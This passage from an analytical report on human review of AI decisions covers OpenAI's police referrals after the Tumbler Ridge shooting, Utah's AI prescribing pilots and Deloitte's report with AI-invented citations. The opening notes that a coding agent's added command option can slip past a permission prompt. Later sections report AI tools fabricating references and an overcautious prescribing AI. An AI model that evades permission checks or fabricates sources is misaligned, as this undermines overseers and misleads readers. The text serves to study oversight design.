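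The existing settings don't quite offer this. A user can stay in auto mode and add a rule that forces a prompt for certain commands, such as those that send code to the shared server. But the rule applies before the classifier looks at the command, so the user's answer replaces the classifier's. The rule also recognises only the usual way of writing a command, so if the agent adds an extra option in the middle, the prompt may not appear. An administrator can forbid actions that must never happen, which works whether or not anyone is paying attention.

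Such rules don't help much if people use them only to postpone the decision. Yan had a second group of participants decide in advance whether the agent could take actions such as deleting files or spending money always, never or only with permission. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. This group stopped a smaller share of the unrequested actions than the people who approved actions one by one, by about 20 percentage points. Participants approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through.

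Some users want to approve certain actions themselves even when those actions aren't dangerous. At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, the manager of the platform engineering team configured auto mode not to approve messages and emails to other people. A sender may want to read even a harmless message before it goes out.

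## ChatGPT and threats of violence: when a reviewer should call the police

Some ChatGPT users write about killing someone, and OpenAI's reviewers must judge whether the user might do it and whether to tell the police. A wrong report can send officers to the home of someone who was writing a story or venting anger. If a reviewer doesn't report a real threat, people may be killed.

### From a conversation to a police report

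OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the company's review process as of late April 2026. Software scans conversations for signs of violence. When it flags one, a trained reviewer reads the flagged part, the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. The reviewer needs this context because "I'm going to kill him" may be a threat, a line from a film script or an exaggerated complaint about a brother.

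The reviewer can dismiss the case, act on the account or escalate. If the user has broken the rules badly enough, OpenAI bans all their accounts and tries to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal. Staff investigate cases with signs of serious real-world harm more deeply, assessing the risk against structured criteria and getting help from mental health and behavioural experts in difficult cases. If they find an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police.

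A reviewer reads the conversation after ChatGPT has replied but before anyone reports it to the police, so this is review after action for the replies and review before action for the police report.

A ban and a police report have different thresholds. OpenAI can reverse a ban on appeal, but it can't take back a name it has given to the police, so it is reasonable to require more evidence for a report. As a result, OpenAI considers some users dangerous enough to ban but not to report. A user in British Columbia was in this group in June 2025.

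### Tumbler Ridge

The user had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days. OpenAI's software flagged the account, and reviewers considered whether it broke the rules and whether to tell the police. The company banned the account but did not contact the police. On 10 February 2026, the user, then 18, killed eight people and injured at least 25 in the small town of Tumbler Ridge. Police found most of the victims at the secondary school, where the attacker had apparently shot herself.

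OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after learning of the attack. When the attacker's name became public, the company discovered that she had also used a second account. Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's minister for AI that the company had since changed its criteria and would report the first account if it found that account today. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company hadn't alerted the authorities, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town* (2026).

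The dispute is over what happened inside the company in June 2025. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) relied on people familiar with the matter. Families and survivors give a more damaging account in lawsuits filed in California in April and September. Edelson PC (2026), a law firm that represents some of them, summarised the April complaints, and OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) describes the September ones.

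| | OpenAI's statements | The Wall Street Journal's sources | The lawsuits' allegations |
|---|---|---|---|
| What staff concluded | The account showed no "credible and imminent planning" that met the threshold | About a dozen staff debated it, and some urged leaders to alert the police | A specialist safety team found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the RCMP |
| Who decided | Not stated | The company's leaders | The leaders; in the September complaints, the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy |

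According to Global News, the April complaints also claim that the decision was "a question of corporate survival" for OpenAI, because reports to the police would have shown how often it identified its users as threats to life. The Journal's report doesn't support or contradict this. OpenAI told the newspaper that it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause.

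### Who had the last word

In all of these accounts, the software had found the user and people had read the conversations eight months before the attack. The decision in June depended on how much evidence OpenAI required before calling the police and on whose view prevailed when staff disagreed, so a better detector or a shorter queue would not have changed it.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI's system for recognising banned users who return later missed the attacker's second account. The lawsuits allege that the attacker continued the same conversations there. Energeticcity.ca's *Tumbler Ridge B.C. families sue Altman and OpenAI over shooting* (2026) reports that they also claim OpenAI gave banned users clear instructions for opening a new account. A company that bans someone without reporting them depends heavily on detecting their return, since the ban doesn't make the person less dangerous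 and the company can no longer see what they are writing.

Escalation can send a case to someone with more authority but less expertise. If the September complaints are right, people whose job included protecting the company's reputation overruled people trained to assess threats. That would be a worse failure than the one the Journal described, because the Journal's account is also consistent with managers deciding a hard case under a strict rule. So far, the complaints are the only public source for the more serious allegation.

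The rule for combining two opinions can matter as much as the opinions. Suppose the specialists and the leaders would each report 80% of the real threats that reach them and 10% of the harmless users, and their mistakes are independent. If both groups must agree, as in Meta's cross-check, OpenAI reports 64% of the real threats and 1% of the harmless users. If either group can make the report, OpenAI reports 96% of the real threats and 19% of the harmless users. OpenAI could also let the specialists decide and require leaders who overrule them to write down their reasons, so that a court or regulator could examine those cases later.

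### Target, means and timing

Under the old test, OpenAI looked for evidence of whom the user meant to attack, how and when. OpenAI hasn't published the full criteria, but O'Leary wrote that the new ones are more flexible because a user may be dangerous without discussing "the target, means, and timing" with ChatGPT.

A Florida case would probably have passed the old test. A 25-year-old man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, and described the places she often went. OpenAI reported him to the FBI. According to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese account of the court records, police then visited the woman and learned that he had been harassing her with calls and messages from a series of phone numbers. They arrested him in May 2026. In August he pleaded guilty to three charges, including aggravated stalking and making written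 threats to kill, and received eight years' probation with no prison sentence.

He had also told ChatGPT that he had bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun. His lawyer later said that he owned no guns, according to the Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*. He had named a target, a time and weapons, but he may have invented the weapons. OpenAI's reviewers had no way to check whether he owned guns, but the police did. The police could also talk to the woman, and the messages he had sent her were probably better evidence than anything he had written to a chatbot.

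A user who plans an attack without saying whom they will attack or when would not meet the old criteria, however worrying the rest of the conversation. The new criteria let reviewers infer the danger from the whole pattern. That should catch more real threats, but it will also flag more novelists and more people with violent thoughts they will never act on. Reviewers will probably disagree more often too, because it is easier to agree on whether a user named a date than on whether they sound dangerous.

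OpenAI still requires the risk to be imminent, but the Tumbler Ridge attack came eight months after the ban. A reviewer who judged in June that no attack was imminent would have been right in the ordinary sense of the word. If OpenAI would now report the same account, it must either be reading "imminent" loosely or seeing signs of urgency it overlooked before. A clearer test would be how likely the user is to attack someone within a stated period, such as a year.

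O'Leary's claim that the new criteria would have led to a report is also hard to assess, since whoever applied them to the account already knew about the attack. OpenAI could test the claim by removing identifying details from the attacker's conversations, mixing them with 50 similar ones from users who never hurt anyone, and giving them all to reviewers who don't recognise the case. The new criteria would be an improvement if the reviewers would report the attacker and three of the others, but too loose to be much use if they would report the attacker and 40 of the others.

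In late February O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had brought in experts to refine the criteria "several months ago", which suggests that at least some of the changes came before the attack. If so, OpenAI could have applied them to the accounts it had recently banned without a report. O'Leary doesn't mention any such check. U.S. Bank re-examined old transactions after it lifted its caps on alerts and found more than two thousand cases to report. A company that decides its threshold for calling the police was too high should also re-examine its old cases, because the users it decided not to report may still be dangerous.

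### How many harmless users for each attacker

Attackers are so rare that even a very accurate rule for reporting users would flag far more harmless people than attackers. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, and 100 of them, or one in ten million, will carry out a serious attack this year after writing something about it to the chatbot. The figures in the table are invented, but any such rule would involve a similar tradeoff.

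| Threshold for a report | Attackers reported | Harmless users reported | Harmless users per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: target, means and timing all stated | 20 | 100 | 5 |
| Middle: strong signs of a plan, some details missing | 50 | 2,000 | 40 |
| Loose: repeated interest in carrying out an attack | 80 | 20,000 | 250 |

The loose rule wrongly reports only one harmless user in 50,000, yet more than 99% of its reports are about people who will not attack anyone. Moving from the strict rule to the middle one adds reports of 30 attackers and 1,900 harmless users, or about 63 harmless users for each attacker. Moving from the middle rule to the loose one adds another 30 attackers, but with 600 harmless users for each one.

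A report doesn't always prevent an attack. If the police stop a third of the attackers they hear about, moving from strict to middle prevents ten attacks, with 190 users wrongly reported for each attack prevented. Moving from middle to loose prevents another ten, with 1,800 wrongly reported for each. Some people would accept even 1,800 wrong reports to prevent one school shooting if those users got nothing worse than a phone call, but few would if the police detained them for weeks.

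The word "harmless" is also too simple. The Florida man may never have intended murder, but he was frightening a real woman, and the report led the police to her. Some other reports would lead the police to people who are a danger only to themselves. A count of attacks prevented includes neither these benefits nor the harm to people who had done nothing wrong.

### Privacy and public safety

People tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell a friend. If they learn that a dark remark may lead to a police visit, some will stop writing about their dark thoughts, including people whom ChatGPT might have persuaded to call a helpline. A police visit can also be dangerous, especially for someone in a mental health crisis. A private company decides whether to call the police, and its reviewers may misread a conversation and have no power to question anyone.

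An opinion piece in The Epoch Times argues that the heavy penalties and unclear duties in a Canadian bill would push AI companies to protect themselves, even if that harms their users. The bill contains no penalty for failing to report a user, so this fear is partly misplaced, but lawsuits have a similar effect. The families of people killed in an attack can sue a company that knew of the threat and did not report it, while a user reported by mistake may suffer only a brief scare and have little to claim for. As a result, a company that thinks mainly about its legal costs will report too many people.

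People who put public safety first reply that a stranger has already read the conversation, so most of the privacy is gone, and the remaining question is whether someone who could prevent a death should also know. The police may also have information that would settle a doubtful case. According to the Journal, officers had gone to the Tumbler Ridge attacker's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns. Nobody could connect what the police knew about the guns with the conversations OpenAI had.

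The table can show how much a second source of information might help. Suppose half of the attackers, but only 2% of harmless users, have a police record that involves guns or violence. If the police check the 20,080 names from the loose rule against their records, they are left with 40 attackers and 400 harmless users, or ten harmless users per attacker instead of 250. But they would miss the 40 attackers without a record, and they would have received the names of 20,000 innocent people. A records check is much easier to justify if the police delete the names that produce no leads.

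This argument suggests that OpenAI shouldn't wait for evidence that only the police could find. It doesn't show that a report would have prevented the Tumbler Ridge attack. The police already had reasons to worry about the attacker, and eight months is a long time to keep watching someone who has committed no crime.

Police also need the whole conversation to judge a report properly. Without ChatGPT's replies, an officer can't tell whether a user started a violent scene or was continuing one that ChatGPT had begun. In the Florida case, the records contained the man's messages but not the replies. A lawyer in Brazil has objected to the same omission. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes the case of a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI informed the FBI, which passed the information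 to Brazil's justice ministry. The farmer spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic bracelet, and he denies guilt.

Reports can also take a long time to reach local police. The Florida man began writing about his former girlfriend in March, but the local sheriff's office received the records from federal agents only in May. If he made his threat in March, according to the Korean account, the deadline he set had passed weeks before the records arrived. O'Leary promised the Canadian government a direct contact with Canadian police, which could reduce such delays.

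### Telling a friend or a parent

How much harm a false alarm does depends on who receives it. Since May 2026, adult users have been able to name a friend or relative whom ChatGPT may alert if the user appears to be at serious risk of self-harm. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains the steps. The chosen person must first accept the role. If the software later detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with that person. A small team of trained people then reviews the case and must approve any notification. The message gives only the general reason for the alert and encourages the contact to check in. It includes none of the chat.

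If the reviewer is wrong, a friend makes an unnecessary phone call. The user has agreed in advance to the alert and chosen who gets it. Both are good reasons to set a lower threshold for the alert than for a police report. However, the feature covers only self-harm, and extending it to threats against others would be risky because the trusted contact could be the target.

OpenAI aims to review these cases in under an hour. Meeting that target takes more staff than the caseload alone would require. Suppose one reviewer is on duty, a case takes 15 minutes, and cases keep the reviewer busy 75% of the time. By the formula used for U.S. Bank's alerts, the average wait is 45 minutes, so the average case takes an hour including the wait, and more than a third take longer. Keeping one reviewer on duty day and night requires about five employees. They must spend much of their working time reading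 about suicide, like the social media moderators whose health suffered. OpenAI has set no public target for reviewing threats against other people, where a delay could be just as serious.

OpenAI may also alert a parent whose account is linked to a teenager's after its software and reviewers detect signs of acute distress. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that since July 2026 the company has also told linked parents when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. A parent may know whether there is a gun in the house, which a reviewer cannot find out from a chat.

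### Over 200 reports to the police

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 reports to law enforcement between July and September. It claimed the reports were making "a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to news stories about two cases. Rijo points out that OpenAI gave no figure for any earlier quarter, no breakdown by country and no count of arrests or charges.

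If OpenAI referred 200 people to the police, that total wouldn't show whether 150 of them were dangerous or only 10, or whether the company had missed a thousand others. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page for the first half of 2026 gives exact counts of other disclosures, including 126,597 reports about child exploitation and 28 emergency requests from governments, but no figure for threats of violence. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026, but the company hasn't committed to publishing particular figures.

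Even a willing company would find it hard to produce useful figures. The police may never tell OpenAI what they found. If a report leads them to stop an attack early, the user may look much the same afterwards as someone who was never going to attack, which makes it hard to tell whether the report was right. A random sample of unreported users wouldn't help much either, because even if one in 1,000 of them later attacked someone, a sample of 200 would most likely contain no attackers.

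OpenAI can find cases it missed by searching for an attacker's accounts whenever the police name one, as it did after Tumbler Ridge. It can then publish how many of these accounts it had flagged, banned or reported before the attacks. It could also have a second team independently judge a sample of past cases, to see how often the outcome depends on who reviews the case.

Other companies face the same choice. Anthropic reported a Florida woman who had described violent ideas to its chatbot Claude, and she now faces a felony charge, according to Wilkins (2026), *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*. In December a coalition of American state and local prosecutors called for stronger safeguards against the use of chatbots to plan gun violence, according to ABC News (2026), *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence*.

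British Columbia's government sued OpenAI in September over its failure to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). Witnesses to the attack had announced 30 new lawsuits earlier that month. The province's premier said OpenAI had caused these lawsuits by leaving mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*). The courts may have to decide whether a company that has read a threat owes a legal duty to the people the threat might endanger.

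In June, Canada's federal government introduced an online safety bill, *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026). It would not require chatbot companies to report dangerous users to the police, whereas US banks must report suspicious transactions. If a user expressed an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot would have to break off the conversation and direct them to a crisis service where they could talk to a person. Companies would also have to tell a new regulator what criteria, "if any", they use for police reports, how many reports they made, to which agencies, and the circumstances of each. A company with no criteria could comply by saying so. The bill doesn't require companies to disclose whether the threats turned out to be real.

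British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but found it fell short of what the province wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). A stricter version would raise constitutional questions. The Department of Justice Canada's statement on how the bill affects rights, *Bill C-34* (2026), explains that a law authorising a search must intrude on privacy no more than reasonably necessary. A duty to pass private conversations to the police would probably have to meet that test, and it might fail if a loose threshold exposed hundreds of harmless users for each attacker.

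Geist (2026) points out in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* that much of the bill's effect will depend on regulations that don't exist yet and a regulator the government hasn't set up. The regulations could add further duties for cases where a user threatens to kill someone. By 5 December the parliamentary committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). Most of the debate has been about banning children under 16 from social media.

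## Prescriptions by AI in Utah: reducing review in stages

On 5 October 2026 Utah began testing a gradual reduction in review with Nolla Health, a company whose AI prescribes acne treatments to adults. Physicians approve every prescription at first and later check only a sample. Because there are many patients and a physician can judge each prescription quickly, a company can measure its AI's mistakes and then decide how much review it still needs. This is harder for OpenAI, which seldom finds out whether it was right not to report a user, because so few users attack anyone.

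### From a photograph to a prescription

The AI uses photographs of the patient's face and their answers to medical questions. It can choose only from preapproved treatments, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). These are creams and gels such as tretinoin and azelaic acid, not tablets. The service starts at $4.99 a month, according to Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026).

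Utah normally allows only licensed professionals to prescribe, but the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can set such rules aside for one company for a limited time. Its contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), lasts 12 months and covers only the service Nolla proposed. Nolla's terms of use must not exclude liability for medical harm from the AI's outputs.

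According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* page, the AI must turn away or escalate anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, has severe acne, or has a condition that makes the treatment unsafe. The state calls these rules hard stops. Patients can also ask for a free consultation with a physician at any time. After a severe adverse event, a critical system failure or a data breach, Nolla must tell the state within 24 hours and go back to having physicians review every prescription.

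In the first stage, two physicians independently review each prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. The AI moves to the second stage only if they agree with it in at least 95% of cases and it has missed no hard stops. In the second stage, physicians still check every prescription, but only after the pharmacy has received it. ASCO AI in Oncology describes this check as daily, while the state's page describes it as weekly. With a weekly check, a patient could use the wrong cream for several days before anyone noticed.

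### The earlier pilot for renewals

Utah had already tried a similar plan with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The company signed its agreement in October 2025 and opened the service in January 2026, charging $4 per renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains the original drug list, which has more than 160 entries, including antidepressants, blood pressure drugs and blood thinners. The AI may not renew controlled substances, start a new drug or change a dose.

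A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle, and the system searches a database for a more recent prescription. The AI then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent tests. If the answers conflict or the case falls outside clinical guidelines, the AI escalates the case to a physician. The patient and the pharmacist can also escalate it.

A third company, Legion Health, has a renewal pilot with stricter conditions for moving on, which the Utah Department of Commerce has published.

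| | Nolla | Doctronic | Legion Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI prescribes | New acne treatments | Renewals | Renewals |
| Physicians approve every prescription in advance | First 100 patients | First 250 prescriptions in each medication group | First 250 requests |
| Physicians check every prescription afterwards | Next 500 patients | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests |
| Physicians check a sample | From then on | 5–10% a month | Monthly |
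| Agreement needed to move on | 95% | No figure in the agreement | Over 98%, then over 99% |

The state changed the length of Doctronic's first stage from 250 cases in total to 250 in each medication group. That is a better test, because 250 renewals of blood pressure tablets would show little about antidepressants. A group may still be too broad, since 250 cases spread evenly over ten drugs give only 25 for each. The state also removed two drugs from the list, butalbital and flecainide.

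According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, physicians were still approving every renewal after about three months, and the state had received no reports of serious incidents. Doctronic rated the risk no higher than "minor-to-moderate" in any case where a physician disagreed with the AI. Outside testers who tried to make the system fail found weaknesses, but the state thought these were unlikely to harm ordinary patients. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

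Results for the first five months came out in May. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, TechTarget reports, and physicians mostly agreed with the recommendations. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, describes the system as overcautious and reports that clinicians agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. That is a fair comparison, because good clinicians often differ. But Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* points out that the sample was small and that Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the cases. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

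The agreement rate also depends on which cases the AI escalates. It was measured on the 72% of cases the AI decided itself, which were probably the easier ones. If Doctronic later adjusted the AI to escalate only 10%, the AI would be deciding harder cases and the earlier agreement rate would no longer apply. The state says companies gain nothing by escalating less, but someone has to pay for the physician's time each escalation takes.

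### What a clean record can prove

Suppose physicians check Nolla's first 100 prescriptions and find no errors. If the true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of *n* correct prescriptions in a row is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With an error rate of 3%, the chance that 100 prescriptions are all correct is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5%. A first stage without errors therefore rules out, at 95% confidence, only error rates above about 3%. Dividing 3 by the number of error-free cases approximates this limit, giving 1.2% for 250 cases and 0.6% for 500.

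The second stage produces this better evidence by putting patients at some risk. If the error rate were 3%, about 15 of the 500 patients in that stage would get a wrong prescription before a physician reviewed it. For an acne cream that may be acceptable, since most mistakes would mean some irritation or a few wasted weeks.

Nolla, however, can move to the next stage even if physicians disagree with some of its recommendations. With 95 agreements out of 100, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 10%. An AI with a long-run disagreement rate of 8% would still have about an 18% chance of passing. Many disagreements may be harmless, because two good physicians can choose different creams for the same patient. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases, but that figure doesn't show whether the disagreements were matters of preference or dangerous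 mistakes. Doctronic's practice of rating the risk of each disagreement is more informative.

Missed hard stops are more serious, but the first stage may include very few patients who should trigger one. If there are ten and the AI catches all of them, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%. Testers can get a better estimate by running several hundred invented patients through the system. But if a real patient doesn't mention a pregnancy, neither the AI nor a physician who reads the same answers will know about it.

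All these limits assume that the physician notices every error. If physicians notice only half, 100 cases with no detected errors are consistent with an error rate of almost 6%. If they were as inattentive as the testers who approved coding agents' commands, the rate could be 22%. Using two physicians helps, but both will miss a problem that doesn't show in the photograph. The state could measure how many errors physicians miss by having a dermatologist examine some patients in person. It could also put a few deliberately wrong recommendations in the review queue and remove them before they reach a pharmacy.

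### How large the sample should be

In the third stage, physicians sample prescriptions partly to detect whether the AI is getting worse. Suppose the error rate rises from 1% to 3%. If physicians check 65 random prescriptions a week, or 260 in four weeks, they can expect 2.6 errors at the old rate and 7.8 at the new one. An alarm set to go off at six errors would catch the rise within four weeks 79% of the time. It would also go off in about 5% of four-week periods when the error rate had not changed. The table shows results for other sample sizes, assuming physicians notice every error.

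| Prescriptions checked per week | Errors in four weeks that raise the alarm | False alarm while the rate is still 1% | Alarm when the rate is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 6% | 34% |
| 25 | 3 | 8% | 58% |
| 65 | 6 | 5% | 79% |
| 100 | 8 | 5% | 91% |

The state's minimum for this stage is a monthly audit of 10% of prescriptions, although ASCO AI in Oncology reports a weekly sample for Nolla. A percentage is a poor way to set the minimum, because the chance of noticing a change depends mostly on how many cases physicians check. A 10% sample gives 65 cases a week only if the AI issues 650 prescriptions a week. The state could instead require physicians to check 65 prescriptions a week, or all of them when there are fewer.

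Even a large sample could miss a rare, severe harm. If one patient in 10,000 has a dangerous reaction, there is only about a 6% chance that any of the 600 patients in the first two stages will have one. After that, a 10% sample would leave out nine in ten of the affected patients. A physician who reviewed such a case might still find nothing wrong, because the prescription looked reasonable and the reaction came later. To find these harms, a company has to ask patients how they are doing some weeks after treatment. Doctronic plans to survey patients in its third stage, but mainly about their satisfaction with the service.

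### When physicians should go back to checking everything

A record of 500 good prescriptions applies only to the version of the AI that wrote them. Doctronic's proposal includes regular updates and training on clinical outcomes, but its three stages don't include a return to full review after an update. A new version could make mistakes that the old one never made. The company could first run it on stored cases and compare its answers with the physicians' earlier decisions, which costs little. Physicians could then approve the new version's first 100 or so prescriptions before they are issued.

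Later patients may also differ from the first ones. Suppose only ten of Nolla's first 100 patients have dark skin. Even if the AI made no mistakes with those ten, its error rate for dark-skinned patients could be as high as 26%, and it might treat many more of them later. Patients may also learn which answers get them a prescription, and physicians would see little of this misuse while the service was new.

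The state already requires full review after a severe adverse event. It should require the same when a company changes its model or adds a drug, when the AI misses a hard stop, or when errors in the sample reach the alarm level. If the problem affects only one drug or group of patients, physicians could return to full review for only those prescriptions. A sudden fall in escalations should at least prompt an investigation, since the AI may be deciding cases it used to escalate.

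After a rare event, another 100 clean cases would be almost no evidence that the company has fixed the problem. If the event happens to one patient in 10,000, there is a 99% chance that none of the next 100 patients will experience it, even if the company has changed nothing. The company has to find the cause before physicians relax their checks again.

### Access, cost and the physicians' objections

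Without the AI, many patients wouldn't see a careful physician. New patients in large American cities wait an average of about 26 days for an appointment, according to survey data cited by Medical Economics (2026). According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care physicians in at least some areas, and clinicians often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient. If clinicians do often skip that conversation, an AI that asks about side effects every time could be an improvement.

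The low price depends on reducing review. Suppose the AI makes an error in 1% of acne prescriptions, an error costs $200, a review costs $10 and physicians catch 90% of errors. Each review prevents $1.80 of harm, so reviewing every prescription makes sense only while the state is still learning how good the AI is. If an error with a blood thinner costs $20,000, each review prevents $180 of harm at the same rates and is well worth paying for, even after a long clean record. Acne creams are therefore a much better candidate for this plan than some of the drugs on Doctronic's list.

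Physicians have objected mainly to the renewals. In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The board had heard about the pilot only after its launch. It argued that every refill needs a clinical judgement, because patients who refill without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that medical professionals had vetted the plan and that physicians were still approving every renewal. That was a good reason not to suspend the pilot in April, but it did little to justify the later stages. The board has since set up a working group that comments on new proposals.

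The American College of Physicians, or ACP, objects that agreement rates don't by themselves establish that the AI is safe to use independently. A refill request can also be a chance to discover that a patient is getting worse. The AI's questions and escalation rules are meant to catch this, but a physician who reads the record can't tell what a better question would have revealed. Drug Topics (2026) quotes a critic of the pilot who says that the AI can't measure a patient's blood pressure before renewing lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure, whereas a pharmacist can. But pharmacists still see each renewal and can send it to a physician. The AI could also ask for a recent reading and escalate if the patient has none.

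Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can't waive federal law, and asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs federal approval. Utah says its agreements affect only state rules, which leaves her question open. It is also uncertain who would be liable for a mistake. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said the courts "have not worked that out", according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026).

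On 24 November the state published a draft law that would settle part of this. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that "meaningful review" would require a licensed provider to evaluate each output before it reaches the patient, with the authority to change or reject it. A review wouldn't count if it covered only a sample, took place afterwards, or was done by someone with too many cases or too little time. California's definition of human involvement lacks the last condition.

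By that definition, only the first stage of these pilots includes meaningful review. An AI past that stage could operate only under a temporary agreement like Nolla's. The company that controls the AI would count as a health care provider, and patients could sue the company for malpractice.

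## Generated documents and code: choosing what a person should check

A physician can review one of Nolla's acne prescriptions quickly because it contains a single decision. A consultant's report or a computer program can contain hundreds, and someone who checks a few carefully may still approve work that is wrong in many other places.

### A report that passed its checks

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system that automates penalties for people on benefits, such as pausing their payments. Deloitte delivered its final report on 4 July 2025. Three days earlier, an official had sent the firm a list of twelve problems, according to emails DEWR later released. Nine were broken links in footnotes and three were about page numbers. The official didn't question whether any of the cited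 works existed. Some were invented, and these had no links in the final version, so clicking links would not have exposed them.

Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, found the errors after publication, according to *Deloitte AI report* (2025), a copy of a newspaper story. On 22 August a journalist sent DEWR the first of them. Six footnotes cited a book on welfare law attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that it did not exist. The footnotes gave page numbers, such as 47–9, which made it look as if someone had consulted the book.

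Deloitte replied that day that the errors were limited to the footnotes and reference list. Five days later the journalist pointed out that the report also quoted a judge from paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that had no such paragraphs. In September Deloitte told Australia's finance department that it had used generative AI to complete citations and summarise a legal case, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. The client, DEWR, had agreed to AI tools only for analysing computer code, according to letters it released. It demanded the return of the final instalment of A$97,587.11.

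Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, reported that the firm agreed to a partial refund. It also corrected the references and the case summary, and maintained that its findings and recommendations were unaffected. The public notice in DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review Final Report* (2025) mentions only "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". The newspaper counted more than a dozen deletions of nonexistent references and footnotes.

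Deloitte has had other such cases. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, describes a healthcare report for a Canadian province that allegedly cited fake studies under real researchers' names. Stanciuc (2026), in *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*, writes that Western Australia is seeking a refund for a report on universities that contained fake references and wrong sums.

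### Many claims and no single label

A card payment is either genuine or fraudulent, and the cardholder can usually say which. Deloitte's report can't usefully be labelled right or wrong as a whole, because a recommendation can be sound even if the footnote under it is invented. A reviewer therefore has to divide the text into claims and judge each one.

With many claims, even a low error rate produces many faulty documents. If a text has *n* claims, each with a chance *p* of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is

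1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each of 40 claims independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. For 140 claims it is 94%. A reviewer who catches 90% of the errors in the 40-claim text reduces the chance that an error remains to 8%, but one who catches half reduces it only to 33%.

Errors in real documents are rarely independent. If the 40 claims all rested on one source that was wrong 2% of the time, only 2% of documents would contain an error, but all 40 claims in those documents would be wrong. Clustered errors help a reviewer, because one bad reference is a reason to check the others from the same source. The six footnotes to Crawford's nonexistent book were such a cluster.

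A reference can also be real and still not support the claim. Deloitte proposed replacing all six footnotes with the same chapter from a real book, which Crawford had co-written, and gave no page numbers. A reviewer can confirm in a minute that the chapter exists, but has to read it to find out whether it supports six different passages. Even then, experts may disagree, as Deloitte and its critic did over whether another cited article supported the firm's recommendation or argued against it.

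### Signals for choosing what to check

A language model gives each possible next word a probability, so a program can mark the passages where the words it chose had the lowest probabilities. But a low probability may only mean that there were several good ways to phrase the sentence, and a plausible publisher and year can get a high probability even when the book being cited doesn't exist.

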